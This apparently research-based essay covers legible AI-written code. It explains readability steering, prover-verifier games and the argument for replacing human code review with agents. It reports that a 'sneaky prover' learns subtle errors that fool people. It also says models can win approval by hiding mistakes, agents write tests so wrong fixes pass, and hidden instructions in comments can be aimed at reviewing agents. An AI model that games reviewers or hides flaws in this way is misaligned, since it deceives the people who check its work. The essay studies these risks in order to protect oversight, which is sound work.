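A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and changing those numbers changes what it writes. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, used this to push models towards more comments, clearer names and lower cyclomatic complexity:

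1. They collected pairs of solutions to the same problem, one better than the other on one of the three properties.
2. They fed both to the model and recorded how its internal numbers differed. From many pairs, they worked out a main direction of difference for each property.
3. They kept the three directions at right angles to one another, so that pushing on one property would interfere less with the others.
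4. They added the directions to the model's internal numbers while it worked:

new state = old state + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃

Each *d* is a direction, and each *c* sets how strongly to push in that direction. This requires no retraining, so a team could increase comments for beginners and reduce them for experts.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on three open models with 13 to 14 billion parameters. At the strengths they chose, correctness fell by 0.28% to 0.95%, and stronger steering reduced it further. But they measured correctness by asking the model which of four programs was right, not by running code it wrote. For readability, they asked the model yes-or-no questions about code and checked whether it now assigned a higher probability to readable versions. They did not ask people to read or review anything.

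Their examples also show that the choice of property matters a lot. In one pair, a one-line function reverses the words in a string. The "better" version adds a comment explaining that it splits the string, reverses the words and joins them with spaces, which is already clear from the code. Ye and colleagues counted comments like this as a common fault in AI-written code, and the anti-slop prompt tells agents to leave them out.

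### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to reward a model for work that others can check, and let the style follow from that. Researchers use the term *legibility* for how easily a person or a weaker model can check that an output is correct.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two models against each other. A trusted verifier tries to choose the right answer, while a stronger, untrusted prover tries to persuade it of a particular answer, right or wrong. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) adapted the idea to language models that write out solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and left applying it to code for future work.

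Their game has three roles:

- The *verifier* is a small model, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main experiment. It learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
- The *helpful prover* earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly.
- The *sneaky prover* earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

The two provers are one model with different instructions. Training goes in rounds:

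1. The researchers train the verifier on a balanced set of correct and wrong solutions. They know which are which because every problem has a known answer.
2. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in its assigned role, and the verifier scores them. Suppose one solution scores 2 points above the average for its group. If it is correct, the helpful prover gains 2 points for it and the sneaky prover would lose 2. If it is wrong, the signs are reversed. Any solution that scores below average gets −1.
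3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Without the sneaky prover, the helpful prover could win by finding a style the verifier happens to score highly. The sneaky prover can copy that style in wrong solutions, and the verifier then learns not to rely on it.

Ideally, the prover and verifier would have two properties by the end of the game, though real models only come close to them. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

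As the verifier improved, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one late example, two people share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 is 3.25, rounded up to four gallons, and correctly calculated from there that each person pays $100. A reader who checks only that each step follows from the last could easily miss the division error.

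The game's results also depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from round to round when the two models were equal in size.

### How people did with 45 seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that are legible to a small model are also legible to people. They gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments.

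For comparison, they trained another model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, the game had made the model better at solving mathematics problems, and its solutions were about as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics.

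In a pilot with only ten people, accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. Participants had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have caused the fall, although practice would have worked against it. If the result is right, the same training that produces a clear writer also produces one that is good at fooling people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to supply flawed work for training AI critics.

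### The cost in accuracy and later work

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained with the game solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. This is a large loss, because it doubles the share of wrong answers from 20% to 40%.

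Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions easier to check, because their model used the same text to find the answer and justify it. They suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee built this system, with a "translator" that must keep the solver's answer. On a set of mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, while a model trained on a version of the ordinary game got 22.3%.

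This suggests that most of the tax is avoidable, but the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They also note that their ordinary-game model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to present the wrong answer as convincingly as it can, so the reader's protection depends on how good the verifier is.

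Translating code would be harder. A mathematics problem has one final answer, so a team can easily check whether the translator kept it, but a rewritten program might behave differently only in a rare case. The team would have to run both versions on many inputs and compare the results, as developers have done when moving a program to another language.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that more capable models still don't necessarily write more legible reasoning. It compared how useful the written reasoning of 12 models was to weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but came eleventh for usefulness, while QwQ ranked highly for usefulness with an accuracy of 51%. Reward models, which score answers during training, did not give higher scores to legible reasoning once the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The study had no human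 readers, so it may be weak evidence of what people find easy to check.

### What to reward

When a company trains a model to write checkable code, a readability score is the easiest thing to reward, but the model could raise its score by renaming variables and splitting functions without fixing wrong logic. Scores for written reasoning have the same limitation. Under the rubric in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), confused reasoning can count as legible as long as a person can follow it.

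Human approval seems closer to the goal, but a model can get more of it either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60% of a model's programs are correct and reviewers approve 90% of those. If the model learns a style that raises the share of wrong programs reviewers approve from 30% to 50%, its overall approval rate rises from 66% to 74%, even though its programs are correct no more often.

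| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Programs approved | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% |
| Programs judged correctly | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% |

Training on approval would favour the new style. To gain as much approval by writing more correct programs, the model would have to raise the share that are correct from 60% to about 73%. Wen and colleagues saw this kind of rise in false approvals after rewarding a model for passing a quick check, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The old style would be favoured if the model were trained on reviewers' accuracy instead.

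Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy, again measured in the flawed pilot, did not change significantly.

Rewarding reviewers' accuracy on known defects would therefore be a better target. For code, it could work like this:

1. The model writes a program that passes thorough tests.
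2. A person or a second model plants a bug in some copies and keeps the style the same.
3. Reviewers judge the copies under a realistic time limit, without knowing which ones have a bug.
4. The model earns a reward when the reviewers are right.

A model trained this way would learn whichever style helps reviewers tell good copies from bad ones, whether that means more comments or fewer. It would also need a reward for correctness, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by writing programs so obviously broken that all reviewers reject them.

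The main obstacle is the time people need to review code. The 15,983 judgments in the mathematics experiment took at most 200 hours, at 45 seconds each. When OpenAI tested CriticGPT, its contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on a short piece of code. At that rate, the same number of judgments would take more than 13,000 hours, and training would probably need many more.

AI reviewers could make most of the judgments, while people check a sample to confirm that code that helps AI reviewers also helps human reviewers. The mathematics experiment gives some reason to expect this, but reviewing a large code change is a very different task. The planted bugs would also have to resemble real ones, or the model might learn a style that exposes only artificial mistakes.

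### Whether AI reviewers should replace people

All this effort would matter less if people stopped reading most code. In June 2026, Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argued that they should. The paper reports no new experiment, but it makes three claims:

- Agents can do everything code review is for, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge of the code, and can do it faster and more cheaply.
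- Having agents write code and people review all of it is a dead end. The code looks right and passes its tests, so people approve it without real scrutiny, and the queue grows as agents speed up.
- Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and catches fewer and fewer defects that agents would miss.

Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and bring in a person when the agent is unsure or the risk is high. People would also still review new kinds of architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. The Claude Code team already does something close to this.

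The second claim is the strongest, given how many planted bugs reviewers miss and how fast agents write. But Monperrus goes too far in calling the assurance from human review illusory, since reviewers do find some defects. The paper also supports this claim with a 2015 article about Microsoft, which predates coding agents.

The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Monperrus relies partly on SWE-bench, where agents now fix more than 80% of the reported problems. But someone has already noticed those problems, and noticing them is the reviewer's job. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is more relevant. The best agent alone would have let through about ten more bugs in every hundred than people and the agent together, although the researchers had chosen the bugs so that people had caught exactly half.

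Monperrus also answers the objection that a model reviewing code may miss the same mistakes it tends to make when writing it. The paper proposes using specialised models for security and requiring several independent agents to all agree before a change is accepted. How much the additional agents help depends on how independent they are. If three reviewers each miss 30% of defects, together they will miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are unrelated, but still 30% if they all miss the same defects.

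Agents are most likely to share blind spots when they misunderstand the task in the same way. *Grounding coding agents via dixit* gives a first-hand account of reviewing agents' fixes, which often solve the wrong problem. Their tests pass because the same AI wrote them after the code. Someone who knows what the change was meant to do may notice at once that a fix solves the wrong problem. Monperrus also acknowledges that a malicious author could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a name, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

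Another objection is accountability. Laws and organisations generally assume that a named person made the decision, and automatic approval leaves no such person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the planning of software and in monitoring it after release. That may be right for privacy or fairness, but somebody still has to answer for an ordinary bug that harms a customer. But a person who approves code without understanding it is only formally accountable.

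### What style would still matter for

If teams followed this advice, people would read far less code, but it would be the code where mistakes do the most harm. They would see some of it only after an agent had reported that it was unsure. A reviewer brought in at that point may know little about the change, and needs to find the difficult part quickly and understand what it should do. A team could save money by paying for extra legibility only in these cases, for example by having a second model rewrite the code before a person sees it.

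People would also need to understand code that nobody had read before it failed. When a service goes down, the person repairing it has to work out what the program does, often in a hurry.

Large changes and misleading comments also caused trouble for the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested. But a style that suits an AI reviewer may not suit a person. An agent can search a whole project for every use of a function in seconds, so logic spread over twenty files may trouble it much less than it would a person. If companies train coding models only against AI reviewers, the code could drift towards a style that those reviewers handle well and people can't follow.
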